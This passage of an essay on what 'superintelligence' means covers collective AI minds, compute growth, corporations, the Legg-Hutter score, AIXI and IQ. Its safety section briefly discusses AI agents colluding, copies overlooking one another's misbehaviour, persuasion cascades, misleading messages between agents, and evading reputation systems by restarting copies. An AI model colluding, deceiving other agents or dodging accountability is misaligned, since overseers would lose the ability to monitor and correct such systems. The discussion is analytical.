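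Because digital minds can be copied, a large group of them can consist entirely of copies of its most capable member. Bostrom's MegaEarth needs an enormous population to produce its 700,000 Newtons and Einsteins, because genius is as rare there as on Earth. A developer with one model of that quality would need only 700,000 copies of it.

Digital minds can also share memory. When a chemist tells a colleague about a failed experiment, she compresses months of work into a few sentences, and the colleague has to reconstruct the rest. An AI agent can store everything it saw and did, and another agent can replay the full record. But Genewein and colleagues warn that watching someone else's decisions isn't always enough to learn to make good ones, because the record may not show what caused what.

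The deepest difference is that copies of a neural network can pool what they learn. Training a network means adjusting its *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds. Each example is used to calculate a small change to every weight. Many copies can work on different examples, average the resulting changes, and all apply that average, so that every copy learns from every example. Drexler describes developers of self-driving cars doing something close to this when they collect data from a whole fleet, so that the next version learns from millions of miles of driving a day, while human drivers each have to learn from their own mistakes.

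For now, pooled learning happens mostly before a model goes into use. Genewein and colleagues note that today's training methods produce models with fixed weights, and researchers are still working on *continual learning*, which would let a model keep learning as it works. A million instances working on a disease can read each other's notes, but one instance's discovery doesn't become part of the model itself until the developer trains a new version.

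These advantages also have drawbacks. Identical copies share their blind spots, so they may lack the variety that makes a second opinion useful. Genewein and colleagues name parallel work and diversity as the two main sources of collective intelligence in human organisations, and they consider it an open question how much near-identical language models can benefit from working together. They also report an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that slow communication has helped human thought, because people who can exchange so little have to form compact ideas about the world and each other. Machines that can send everything may never need to form such ideas.

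### Ten billion instances for every one today

Genewein and colleagues estimate how large such groups could become from the growth of *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in the methods that use it. It grows for three reasons. Better hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year. Companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it each year. And better algorithms mean that a given result needs about a third as much computing as it did a year before. Multiplying these gives

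1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to 10. Ten years of tenfold annual growth multiplies effective compute by 10<sup>10</sup>, or 10 billion. Someone who can run one instance of a model today could then run 10 billion, more than the number of people on Earth. At this rate, a company that can run a thousand instances now could run a million in three years.

Small errors in the yearly growth rate become very large over a decade. If effective compute grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, the result after ten years would be about a thousandth as large, because it would be halved ten times. Genewein and colleagues also consider the case where investment stops growing while hardware and algorithms keep improving. They put the remaining growth at fourfold a year, which would make the same work about a million times cheaper after ten years, so a task that costs a billion dollars of computing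 today would cost just under a thousand dollars.

| Growth in effective compute per year | After five years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold (the estimate of Genewein and colleagues) | 100,000 times | 10 billion times |
| Fivefold | about 3,000 times | about 10 million times |
| Fourfold (no growth in investment) | about 1,000 times | about 1 million times |

The figure of 10 billion refers to copies of today's models, which may not be human-level experts. If a human-level model needed a thousand times as much computing as a current one, the factor would fall from 10 billion to 10 million. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that more advanced systems might need much more computing, and that developers may use much of the added computing for research and training. They also stress that trends from the past decade may not last. Even so, the conclusion has a lot of room for error,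 because a factor of ten thousand would be enough to turn a hundred human-level instances into the million of the running example.

### Markets and very large offices

Under the many-minds reading, a large population of experts is a superintelligence only if its members achieve something together. Genewein and colleagues describe two broad ways they might organise.

One way for many agents to work together is through a market. They would buy services from each other, and prices would direct work to whichever agent could do it best. Nobody would have to design the result or understand it. Human markets already work like this to some extent. Bakers and shops supply a city with bread without an official deciding how much it needs.

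A group of AIs could also be directed more centrally than a human organisation. Human organisations need layers of managers because one person can listen to only a few others. An AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, so a very large organisation could do without most of its hierarchy. AI agents might have fewer conflicts of interest than human staff, particularly if they were all copies of one model.

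Whether either arrangement would far outperform its individual members is an empirical question, and experiments on how groups of people and AI agents perform address it more directly than these sketches do. Genewein and colleagues say that researchers understand such emergent group behaviour poorly. Their suggestion that a group's ability might grow in proportion to its size, or even faster, is a hypothesis.

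### Are corporations already superintelligent?

If a system of cooperating minds can be superintelligent, the world may have contained superintelligences for centuries. Two science-fiction writers made versions of this argument in December 2017.

An essay by Ted Chiang starts from Elon Musk's story about an AI given the task of picking strawberries. The AI keeps redesigning itself to pick more of them and destroys civilisation in the process. New Savanna's *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses* (2022) quotes the essay at length. Chiang thought that machines without remorse or insight already existed and that "we just call them corporations", a line quoted in Jason Kottke's *Ted Chiang on the similarities between “civilization-destroying AIs and Silicon Valley tech companies”*. He also thought that technology executives who feared superintelligent AI had "unconsciously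 created a devil in their own image" (Salon, 2017).

Charles Stross made the same comparison in *Dude, you broke the future!* (2018), a talk to a hackers' congress in Leipzig. He dated the development of artificial intelligence to some time between 1553 and 1844, by which he meant "the very old, very slow AIs we call corporations" (quoted in Boucher, *Notes from Charles Stross, “Dude, you broke the future,” talk*). In Boing Boing's (2017) summary of the shared idea, a corporation is a machine that pursues one kind of growth above every moral consideration, and its owners project their fear of it onto computers.

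Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018). He imagined someone noticing that a fusion power plant would resemble a star, announcing that stars are the real fusion power plants, and concluding that nobody will ever build such a plant. The resemblance is real, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Similarly, executives may well project their own image onto AI, as Chiang argues, but that doesn't show that their fear of it is unjustified.

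This is a good reply to anyone who uses corporations to dismiss the idea of dangerous AI. But it doesn't settle whether corporations count as superintelligent, because Alexander could be right about the future even if they were superintelligent in some sense. Genewein and colleagues come close to saying that they are, writing that human general intelligence "aggregates into superintelligent social and organizational entities". However, their own working definition requires a system to outperform large groups of human experts, which no ordinary company does.

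It seems better for a defender of the many-minds reading to accept part of the objection about corporations than to exclude them by setting the bar above them, as Bostrom did in 2014. Corporations are systems of many minds, and they do things that none of their employees could do alone. But they lack nearly all the digital advantages listed. A company can't copy its best engineer or give new staff the memories of those who left, and a lesson that one branch learns may never reach the others. Stross concedes much of this with the word "slow". A group with a corporation's structure but without these limits could be as far beyond today's firms as a modern firm is beyond a village workshop.

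Corporations support the many-minds reading because they show that organisation can produce abilities no individual has. They also show that such abilities don't guarantee good judgement. Chiang complained that corporations lack insight, and adding members or speeding up their messages wouldn't obviously give them any.

### When a group counts as one mind

The single-mind and many-minds readings may sometimes describe the same system. Genewein and colleagues say that one superintelligence may consist of millions of instances, and they set their threshold high partly to avoid separating individuals from collectives. Separating them requires a way to count minds, and the most natural criteria are shared weights, shared memory and shared goals.

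Instances of the same model have the same weights, but that doesn't make them one mind. If it did, the million expert instances would be a single mind from the start, and so would all the copies of a popular chatbot. One copy may be drafting a will while another corrects a student's homework, and neither has any access to what the other is doing. Similarly, sharing genes doesn't give identical twins a shared mind. Copies of a model have more in common than twins, since they also share everything they learned before the copying, but their experiences differ from then on. A single mind doesn't need shared weights either. Amodei allows that his powerful AI might involve several interacting models, and nobody would call it several minds for that reason alone if the parts worked together closely enough.

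Shared memory looks more promising, since it would connect what the copies in Lisbon and Seoul know. It would have to involve more than shared records, because colleagues who use the same files remain separate people. When one instance learned a fact, all the others would need to be able to use it immediately, much as a person who reads a sign can act on it without writing herself a note. Pooled learning has this effect through the weights, though today it works in batches. Like Vinge's bandwidth of connection, this criterion comes in degrees and has no agreed threshold.

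Grouping the cases by shared goals gives a different division. Two copies of one model have the same weights but might pursue opposing aims, for example if they represented opposite sides in a lawsuit. The players in a football team share a goal without becoming one mind. Drexler likewise argues that a system of AI agents need not behave as if it were one agent, even when each member is perfectly rational.

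| Case | Same weights | Shared memory | Shared goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one chatbot serving separate customers | Yes | No | No |
| Copies of one model on opposing sides of a lawsuit | Yes | No | No |
| A corporation | No | In part, through records | In part |
| Copies that pool everything they learn on one project | Yes | Yes | Yes |

More interestingly, a group can have a goal or belief that its members lack. Genewein and colleagues draw here on a theory of *group agents* developed by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. Suppose three instances have to decide whether a drug will shrink a tumour. They agree that it will if it reaches the tumour and kills the cells there. The first instance thinks that both conditions hold. The second thinks that the drug will reach the tumour but won't kill the cells, and the third thinks that it would kill the cells but won't reach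 them. If the group votes on each condition, both pass by two votes to one, so the group concludes that the drug will work, even though two of its three members believe that it won't.

The group's conclusion depends on its procedure as well as on what its members think. English law has long treated some groups similarly. Stewart Kyd, who wrote the first English treatise on corporations in the late 18th century, defined a corporation as "a collection of many individuals united into one body", able in several respects to act as an individual. But a procedure for counting votes is a very limited kind of mind, since a spreadsheet could carry it out. The voting example shows that groups can have views of their own, but not that they have the unity Bostrom had in mind when he called a superintelligence an "intellect".

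None of these criteria decides every case, so there may be no single right answer to how many minds a system contains. Measuring what a system can do doesn't require that number, because one can test the whole system. But the number matters for other purposes. Kolt describes a startup whose founder delegates the work to several AI agents, one of which gathers market data from websites while another searches patents for design ideas. If they break the law, it would help to know whether one agent did so or several, and Kolt cites work by Yonathan Arbel and co-authors on how to count AIs for this purpose.

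### What changes for safety work

If superintelligence is a single mind, the main task of AI safety is to make sure that one very capable model has acceptable goals, and its developer can test it before release. If superintelligence can instead emerge from a group of agents, every agent might pass such a test while the group is still dangerous, because the dangerous ability would exist only once the agents were connected. Customers and companies that had no part in training the agents might be the ones who connect them.

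*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Nenad Tomašev and co-authors, argues that general intelligence might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills, none of which is an AGI by itself. It therefore calls on safety researchers to study the transactions between agents as well as the agents themselves. It proposes that agents deal with each other inside "sandbox" economies, partly or wholly closed off from the human economy, with market rules that discourage harm, auditable records, reputations for the agents, and human oversight.

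Writers who accept the many-minds reading disagree about whether it makes AI safer. Drexler thinks a system of separate services is easier to control than one powerful agent because people can inspect the connections between the parts, restrict the information each part has, and use some systems to check others. He considers collusion between such systems fragile and easy to disrupt. Karnofsky argues that if AI systems had goals at odds with ours and were willing to coordinate, dividing their ownership among many companies and governments wouldn't protect us, because their total number and resources would be what mattered.

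The disagreement depends largely on how independent the systems are. Having one AI check another is useful if they tend to make different mistakes. A digital group can consist entirely of copies of its best member, but a flaw that makes one copy misbehave may also make the others overlook the misbehaviour. Drexler's argument is strongest for specialised systems from separate developers, and weakest for the groups of near-identical agents that companies now build.

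Groups also bring dangers that a single mind doesn't have. Genewein and colleagues mention "persuasion cascades", in which agents convince one another of something false until most of them believe it, and agents that send misleading messages to others in their network. They add that people may be unable to follow AI colleagues who read and write far faster than they do.

Counting minds becomes a practical problem in the sandbox economies that Tomašev and co-authors describe. A reputation encourages good behaviour only if a bad record stays with the agent that earned it. But a company can delete an agent with a bad record and start an identical copy under a new name. It could also run ten thousand copies that praise one another. To prevent this, whoever runs the economy has to decide which copies count as the same agent, and whether a bad record should attach to one instance, every instance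 of the model, or the company that runs them.

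## Superintelligence as an open-ended term

When people call superintelligence "uncapped", they may mean that a more capable mind is always possible. Or they may mean that the word has no fixed threshold of ability above which it applies. The open-ended reading can rest on either claim, and the two are easily confused.

Ordinary words show that the claims are independent. "Rich" has neither an exact threshold nor a ceiling. "Millionaire" has an exact threshold but no ceiling. "Bald" has a ceiling, because a man with no hair is as bald as anyone can be, but nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man has to lose before he is bald.

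The best argument against a threshold is that human ability isn't a special point on the scale of possible minds. It is just the level evolution had reached when people started building computers. Machines also overtake people at different times on different tasks. Picking one moment at which AI becomes superintelligent may therefore be arbitrary.

### From AI to AI++

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), divides the route to superintelligence into three steps. "AI" is a machine at least as intelligent as an ordinary human, and "AI+" is a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is far more intelligent than any human, perhaps as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Chalmers argues that unless something prevents it, AI will lead to AI+, and AI+ to AI++.

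After hearing Chalmers give a talk, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained in a piece for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) that Chalmers wouldn't define any of the three terms, which is "a pretty grave sin" in philosophy. The definitions in the paper partly answer this complaint. AI+ has a threshold, at least in principle. AI++ is defined only by a rough distance, and to use it we would have to compare the gap between a machine and a human with the gap between a human and a mouse. Which gap is larger can depend on whether we subtract or divide, as Scott Alexander found with brain sizes.

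Chalmers argues from AI+ to AI++ by induction. If a machine has some degree of intelligence, we can expect it or its successors to reach the next degree, as in Good's argument about machines that design better machines. But an endless series of improvements can stay below a ceiling, just as the numbers 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on increase forever without reaching 1. The induction therefore leads to minds far beyond ours only if the steps don't shrink too quickly.

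### A continuum with an end

Genewein and colleagues treat machine intelligence as a continuum that runs from AGI through superintelligence to a theoretical endpoint. They say this means they don't need to define exactly where superintelligence begins, as long as the difference between it and AGI is large and clear. They place a system that matches human experts across a broad range of tasks, without exceeding them, somewhere between the two. One of the million expert instances, taken alone, would belong there.

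A continuous scale can still have a threshold. Temperature is continuous, yet water freezes at a particular point. A scale of intelligence could have a similar point, for instance where a system becomes able to improve its own design without help. Genewein and colleagues have a better reason for leaving the threshold vague. Their report is about how AI might get from one region to the other, and moving the threshold slightly wouldn't change the routes.

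They also separate the two meanings of "uncapped" by accepting a ceiling without setting an exact threshold. Both the continuum and its endpoint come from a mathematical definition of intelligence that two of them, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, published almost two decades earlier.

### The Legg-Hutter score

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would apply equally to a person, a dog and a computer program and, unlike an IQ score, wouldn't depend on how other agents perform.

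They imagine an agent that acts and an environment that responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to guess "one" every time, which wins half the rounds. If the coins are biased, a good player will notice and change strategy. Nearly any game, test or job can take this form, because the rewards determine the goal.

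The score of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ)

π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, where no environment can give more than 1 in total. Σ means that we add up the results for every computable environment (every environment that a computer program could simulate).

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. The remaining term, 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup>, gives each environment a weight. K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so each extra bit halves the weight. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a long random string has high complexity.

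Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k<sup>4</sup> − 20k<sup>3</sup> + 70k<sup>2</sup> − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of k, but gives 58 for the fifth. Intelligence test designers count 10 as correct because they expect people to prefer the simpler rule. Giving more weight to simple environments likewise rewards agents that prefer simpler rules.

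Suppose there are only three tasks, with complexities of 2, 4 and 8 bits. Agent A is very good at the simplest task and poor at the most complex one. Agent B is mediocre at the two simpler tasks and perfect at the most complex one.

| Complexity | Weight | A's reward | A's weighted reward | B's reward | B's weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.2250 | 0.6 | 0.1500 |
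| 4 bits | 1/16 | 0.5 | 0.0313 | 0.6 | 0.0375 |
| 8 bits | 1/256 | 0.1 | 0.0004 | 1.0 | 0.0039 |
| **Score** | | | **0.257** | | **0.191** |

Agent A scores well above Agent B. B's perfect result on the most complex task adds less than 0.004 to its score. B would match A's score if its reward on the simplest task rose from 0.6 to about 0.86.

An environment can have very complicated rules and still be easy, for example if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty because Occam's razor is about how complicated an explanation of the world is.

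The weighting gives specialists low scores. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, with a very basic learning program that records which actions have led to rewards and usually repeats them. The basic program scores higher because it can exploit simple patterns in a huge number of environments where Deep Blue can do nothing.

This is a problem for using the score to measure how far a superintelligence exceeds people. The tasks that distinguish a superintelligence from a good human expert, such as designing a drug, are probably complex and have tiny weights. The toy case exaggerates the problem because it has only one task at each level. There are far more complex environments than simple ones, so an agent that improves across a whole class of complex environments gains more than the weight of any one of them. Still, the combined weight of all environments above a given complexity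 shrinks towards zero as that complexity rises. Two agents that have mastered the simple environments could therefore have almost the same score even if they differ enormously in what they can do.

### AIXI and the top of the scale

AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is the agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score. It starts by treating every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, and gives simpler ones higher probability. After each observation, it raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted the observation well and lowers the probability of the others. It then considers every sequence of actions it could take and every possible result, and chooses the action with the highest expected long-run reward.

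AIXI has the highest average result across environments, but it doesn't get the best result in every one. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which someone lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each in turn, "Yes or no?" Saying "yes" earns the note, and saying "no" loses it. By the thirteenth note any intelligent player will be saying "yes", but a thirteenth "yes" gets the player shot. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say "no" and live, and so do better than AIXI.

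The scale has an upper limit of 1 because no environment gives a total reward above 1 and the weights add up to at most 1. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the computable environments include a "hell" that gives no reward whatever the agent does and a "heaven" that always gives the maximum, so every score lies strictly between 0 and 1.

On this measure, ability has a ceiling, and changing the units doesn't remove it. Replacing each score x with x/(1 − x) turns 0.5 into 1, 0.9 into 9 and 0.99 into 99, so scores could be as large as we like. But the order of the scores would stay the same, and AIXI would still be at the top.

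No computer can run AIXI, because that would require knowing the complexity of every environment, which no program can work out. Leike and Hutter show that computable agents can come as close to AIXI's score as we like but can't equal it. There is therefore no most intelligent computer program, since a better one always exists. Machine intelligence still has an upper limit, though, because every program scores below AIXI.

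The proof that programs can come so close to AIXI uses the fact that early rewards matter most in Leike and Hutter's version of the score. A program can therefore do nearly as well as AIXI by looking up AIXI's first moves in an enormous table. Many people would deny that a table is intelligent, but Legg and Hutter don't mind, since they care only about whether a system succeeds, not how. Their score treats intelligence as success at reaching goals, so someone who thinks of intelligence as a trait of a mind has little reason to accept it.

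AIXI's top rank is also less surprising than it seems, because Legg and Hutter derived the score from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had built to reflect the equations for AIXI.

### A different reference machine

The length of the shortest program for a task depends on the language it is written in. The theory replaces the language with a *reference machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program. A theorem shows that changing the machine changes each task's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two machines.

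Even a fixed number of bits can change the scores substantially, because each bit doubles or halves a weight. Suppose that on another machine the third task in the toy case has the shortest program and the first has the longest, so that the complexities are 8, 4 and 2. Agent A's score then falls to 0.060 and agent B's rises to 0.290, which reverses their ranking even though the agents haven't changed.

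Leike and Hutter prove that this can happen to AIXI. They choose a rule, such as always doing nothing, and design a reference machine that makes one strange environment very probable. That environment behaves normally until the agent breaks the rule, and then gives no reward from then on. An AIXI based on this machine obeys the rule as long as it expects at least a small reward for doing so. Because it never breaks the rule, it never finds out that doing so would not end its rewards. If the rule is bad, this AIXI can score close to the minimum on an ordinary machine. On a suitably chosen machine, doing nothing scores close to the maximum.

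Prediction doesn't have this problem because changing the reference machine adds only a limited number of mistakes in sequence prediction, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains. A weather forecaster finds out what the weather was whatever she forecast, but an agent that has to choose actions may never learn what the ones it didn't try would have done. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), AIXI does not eventually act optimally in every computable environment, though researchers had hoped for at least that.

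These machines may seem perverse, but it is hard to say what would make a machine natural. Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that the choice of machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected little difference between simple machines, at least for highly intelligent agents. One attempt to define a natural machine looked for the machines that others can most easily imitate, but it failed because the calculation has no solution. Another idea is to allow only machines that can imitate some standard machine with a short translator. Someone would still have to choose the standard machine, and Leike and Hutter's dogmatic machine can pass the test with a translator of about 10 bits if AIXI obeys the rule whenever it expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward.

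Genewein and colleagues' claim that intelligence forms a continuum depends on a sensible choice of weights as well as on the formula. Leike and Hutter describe a set of weights that puts 99.9% of the total on an environment where the agent's first action sends it to heaven or hell forever. Every agent then scores above 0.999 or below 0.001. The mathematics permits these weights, though they are an absurd way to measure intelligence.

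I think these results damage the score's use as a single number much more than its use for comparing two very unequal agents.

 

Leike and Hutter prove that no agent earns more reward than another in every computable environment. For any agent, however unintelligent, some environment rewards exactly what it does and penalizes agents that act differently. Any claim that one agent is more intelligent overall therefore depends on how the environments are weighted, which is a judgement about which ones count.

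### Scores that nobody can calculate

Since no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, nobody can calculate a Legg-Hutter score exactly. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to work as a test. For example, mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern, although no set of tests can rule out every pattern. If they defined randomness as passing certain tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them.

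A practical test could approximate the score by trying an agent in a large sample of environments, using a computable measure of complexity that also counts running time. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, which predates the score, does this for letter series. Continuing "a, d, g, j" (with m) has a complexity of 9, and continuing "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" (with g) has a complexity of 12. The test gave sensible results with people, but it covers only prediction, not action.

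This reply works for the definition but leaves a gap in the open-ended reading. If superintelligence is the region above human ability, we need to know where human ability lies on the scale, and nobody does. Legg and Hutter suspect that people might not score very highly compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory information. If so, a fairly unimpressive program could count as "above human" by this measure.

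### All computable tasks, or the ones people care about

Most computable environments are of no interest to anyone. A system could be excellent at them on average and useless in a hospital.

One version of this objection uses the "no free lunch" theorems, which show, roughly, that no method beats any other when all possible problems count equally. Legg and Hutter correctly reply that they don't count all problems equally, but their measure then depends on how they weight them. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor meant to justify those weights. Even someone who uses Occam's razor to decide what to believe might doubt that it can determine which successes matter most.

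Genewein and colleagues suggest limiting the score to tasks of "current and future human interest", or giving those tasks more weight. A strict limit would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI, and someone would have to decide what will interest people in the future. They say they don't use the score literally, and their definition of superintelligence refers to tasks of human interest. The mathematics supports their picture of a continuum with an end, but it doesn't establish which systems exceed human ability.

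### Measures that are not real numbers

Samuel Alexander (2020), in *The Archimedean trap*, questions whether real numbers can measure intelligence. Real numbers have the *Archimedean property*: if we keep taking steps of some fixed size, however small, we eventually pass any number. The growth rates of programs' running times don't behave like this. A program whose running time grows as n<sup>2</sup>, where n is the size of its input, is much slower on large inputs than one whose time grows as n. One that grows as n<sup>3</sup> is much slower again, and so on for each higher power. Yet a program whose time grows as 2<sup>n</sup> is eventually slower than any of them.

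Alexander thinks it plausible that intelligence has the same structure. There could be an endless sequence of minds, each significantly more intelligent than the last, and another mind significantly more intelligent than all of them. Real-number scores can't represent this if every significant difference must add at least some fixed amount, because the scores in the sequence would eventually pass the score of the mind above them. Letting the gaps shrink would keep the minds in the right order, but it would make large differences look small.

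The Legg-Hutter score has this problem in any case. If a gap of 0.01 counts as significant, fewer than a hundred significant steps fit between the lowest score and the highest.

Whether intelligence has a ceiling depends partly on how we measure it. The Legg-Hutter scale has AIXI at the top. Alexander proposes measuring intelligence with *computable ordinals*, which continue counting after all the whole numbers. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω + 1. Logicians already use these ordinals to measure the strength of mathematical theories. There is no largest computable ordinal, so this scale has no highest value.

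If human intelligence exceeded a dog's the way ω exceeds every whole number, no finite number of small improvements to a dog's mind would produce a human one, which would answer Vinge's question. But Alexander only suggests that intelligence might have this structure. His firmest examples come from mathematics, and it isn't clear how to assign an ordinal to skill at diagnosing illnesses.

Alexander relates his argument to a joke in Legg and Hutter's paper. They complained that people who called their work obviously wrong could never say why, even though one of them had chased a critic out of a conference centre and down the street to ask. Alexander says that if intelligence has the structure he describes, that would be the explanation the critics never gave.

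Another proposal, from *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), compares agents without giving them numerical scores. *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the method as an election in which the environments vote. Each environment votes for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it, or for a tie. In the toy case, agent B would win by two votes to one, although its Legg-Hutter score is lower.

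With infinitely many voters there is no simple majority, so the method uses an *ultrafilter*, a rule that decides which groups of voters are large enough to win. The voters shared by any two winning groups must also form a winning group, which prevents circular results in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With finitely many voters, every such rule lets a single voter decide everything. Other rules exist when there are infinitely many voters, but nobody can write one out in full, and different rules can produce different rankings. The choice of ultrafilter therefore raises much the same problem as the choice of reference machine. An election also only ranks agents, so it can't show that one is far more intelligent than another.

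### Vague or empty

A defender of the open-ended reading doesn't need any of these measures and can argue that most useful words are vague. Nobody knows the exact height at which a man becomes tall, but a man of two metres is tall and a man of one and a half isn't. Similarly, a pocket calculator clearly isn't superintelligent, while a system that outperformed all of humanity at every kind of intellectual work clearly would be.

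On his site The Technium (2017), the writer Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is not just vague but "a meaningless concept". He also denies that intelligence can grow without limit. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, finds such arguments unconvincing.

Kelly's point about dimensions is close to Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to a single scale, and the same answer applies: a system that beats people at everything is ahead however we weigh the dimensions. But Kelly's point does make "tall" too simple a comparison, since height has only one dimension. "Healthy" is a better one, because there may be no answer to whether a cheerful man with a bad heart is healthier than a depressed athlete.

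In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) make a more practical complaint. They find "intelligence" and "superintelligence" too slippery for clear reasoning about advanced AI, and prefer to discuss capability and power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. Using separate terms helps because a system might be extremely good at finding flaws in software but have no access to any computer where it could exploit them, and a single word would hide that difference. But "capable" and "powerful" are vague too, so the complaint is a reason to be more specific and doesn't show that "superintelligence" is meaningless.

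How much the vagueness matters depends on how the word is used. Genewein and colleagues can discuss routes to superintelligence without an exact threshold. Two forecasters betting on whether it will arrive by 2035 need one, because they might agree on everything a system can do and still disagree about who won. Before betting, they would have to specify the tasks and the people the system must outperform. A law restricting superintelligent systems would need the same details, much as a law on buying alcohol needs an exact age even though people mature gradually.

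## Can a scale of intelligence extend past the best human?

Anyone who bets on superintelligence or writes a law about it needs a way to state how far a system exceeds human ability. IQ, the scale most people would use, stops being meaningful at about the level of the most intelligent person alive. Several other scales extend further, but each measures something narrower than intelligence.

### Why IQ stops near 195

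The Q in IQ stands for "quotient" because early testers divided a child's mental age by the child's real age. An eight-year-old who did as well as the average ten-year-old got 10/8 × 100, or 125. Modern tests report a *deviation IQ*, which states a person's rank. The publisher gives the test to a sample of people, finds what share of them each result beats, and converts that share into a position on a bell curve:

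IQ = 100 + 15z

Here z is the number of standard deviations above the average, and a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average. Someone who scores higher than 84% of people has a z of 1 and an IQ of 115. The scores form a bell curve because the test's publisher converts them to fit one, so the curve isn't evidence of how ability itself is distributed.

| IQ | z | One person in | Number among 8.2 billion people |
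|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 | 6 | 1.3 billion |
| 130 | 2 | 44 | 190 million |
| 145 | 3 | 740 | 11 million |
| 160 | 4 | 31,600 | 260,000 |
| 175 | 5 | 3.5 million | 2,350 |
| 190 | 6 | 1 billion | 8 |
| 205 | 7 | 780 billion | None |
| 250 | 10 | 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | None |

The top-ranked person among 8.2 billion would have an IQ of about 195, the highest score possible in a population that size. We would expect to need about 16 trillion planets as populous as Earth to find one person with an IQ of 250. The formula still gives a result at 250, but no human could hold the corresponding rank.

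Real tests stop much sooner. If a publisher tries out a test on 2,000 people, the top scorer is one in 2,000, which corresponds to an IQ of about 149, and any higher score is an extrapolation.

IQ scores also depend on who else takes the test. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) notes that publishers have to keep adjusting the questions or recalculating the average, and cites James Flynn's 1987 finding that test results had been rising from year to year. A person who gives the same answers can therefore get a lower IQ on a newer version. A machine's IQ would also fall if its answers stayed the same while people improved.

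### An IQ of 6,455

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thinks we would learn very little if we somehow established that an AI had an IQ of 6,455. We know roughly what an IQ of 130 means because people who have one tend to do well at school and in demanding jobs, but we have no such data for 6,455. The AI might even have special tricks for answering test questions and be less generally intelligent than an ordinary adult.

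A more basic objection is that we couldn't establish an IQ of 6,455, because there is no population in which to rank the AI. The score is about 424 standard deviations above the average. A person that exceptional would be one in a population whose size takes about 39,000 digits to write, compared with about 80 digits for the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a more modest claim about progress. According to Kowatek's *Why IQ is a poor test for AI*, he said that "every year we move one standard deviation of IQ", but warned that this was "not scientifically accurate" and "just a vibe or spiritual answer". Taken literally, his claim means that an AI of average intelligence would move down the table by one row a year. After six years it would be level with the eight most intelligent people alive, and in the seventh it would pass beyond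 the human range and IQ could no longer describe its progress.

Even within the human range, the yearly 15-point steps may not be equal gains in ability. The first step, from 100 to 115, takes the AI past 2.8 billion people, and the sixth takes it past about 2,300. A ranking can't show whether the AI's ability grew by the same amount in both.

Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese technology company SoftBank, predicted that a computer would have an IQ 1,000 times that of the average human (Pressman, 2017, *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says*). Since the average is 100, that would be an IQ of 100,000, or 6,660 standard deviations above average. But the average is 100 only because test makers chose that number. If they had chosen an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, a score 1,000 times the average would be 4,995 standard deviations above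 it, so the same prediction would describe a much less intelligent computer.

Fortune (2024) reported that Son was predicting AI "10,000 times smarter than even the most intelligent person on the planet". This version raises both the multiplier and the intelligence of the person used for comparison, and it gives no unit. Although Son said "smarter", the claim could make sense if it were about speed, like Bostrom's brain emulation that runs 10,000 times as fast as the original.

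The SoftBank chief's 2026 prediction was easier to check. Income Magazine's *Şeful SoftBank spune că următorul model OpenAI este proiectat de inteligenţa artificială* reports that he expected AI to surpass humans in 70 to 80% of fields, and in many of them to be perhaps ten times as capable as an ordinary person. A tenfold difference can be measured in fields with natural units, such as pages translated per hour at a given quality, but in others, such as legal advice, someone would have to invent a unit first.

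### IQ tests for chatbots

People on social media have given IQ tests to AI models and ranked the results. One expert Kowatek quotes calls this "comparing apples with oranges". Bostrom's worry about special tricks also applies to ordinary scores on these tests.

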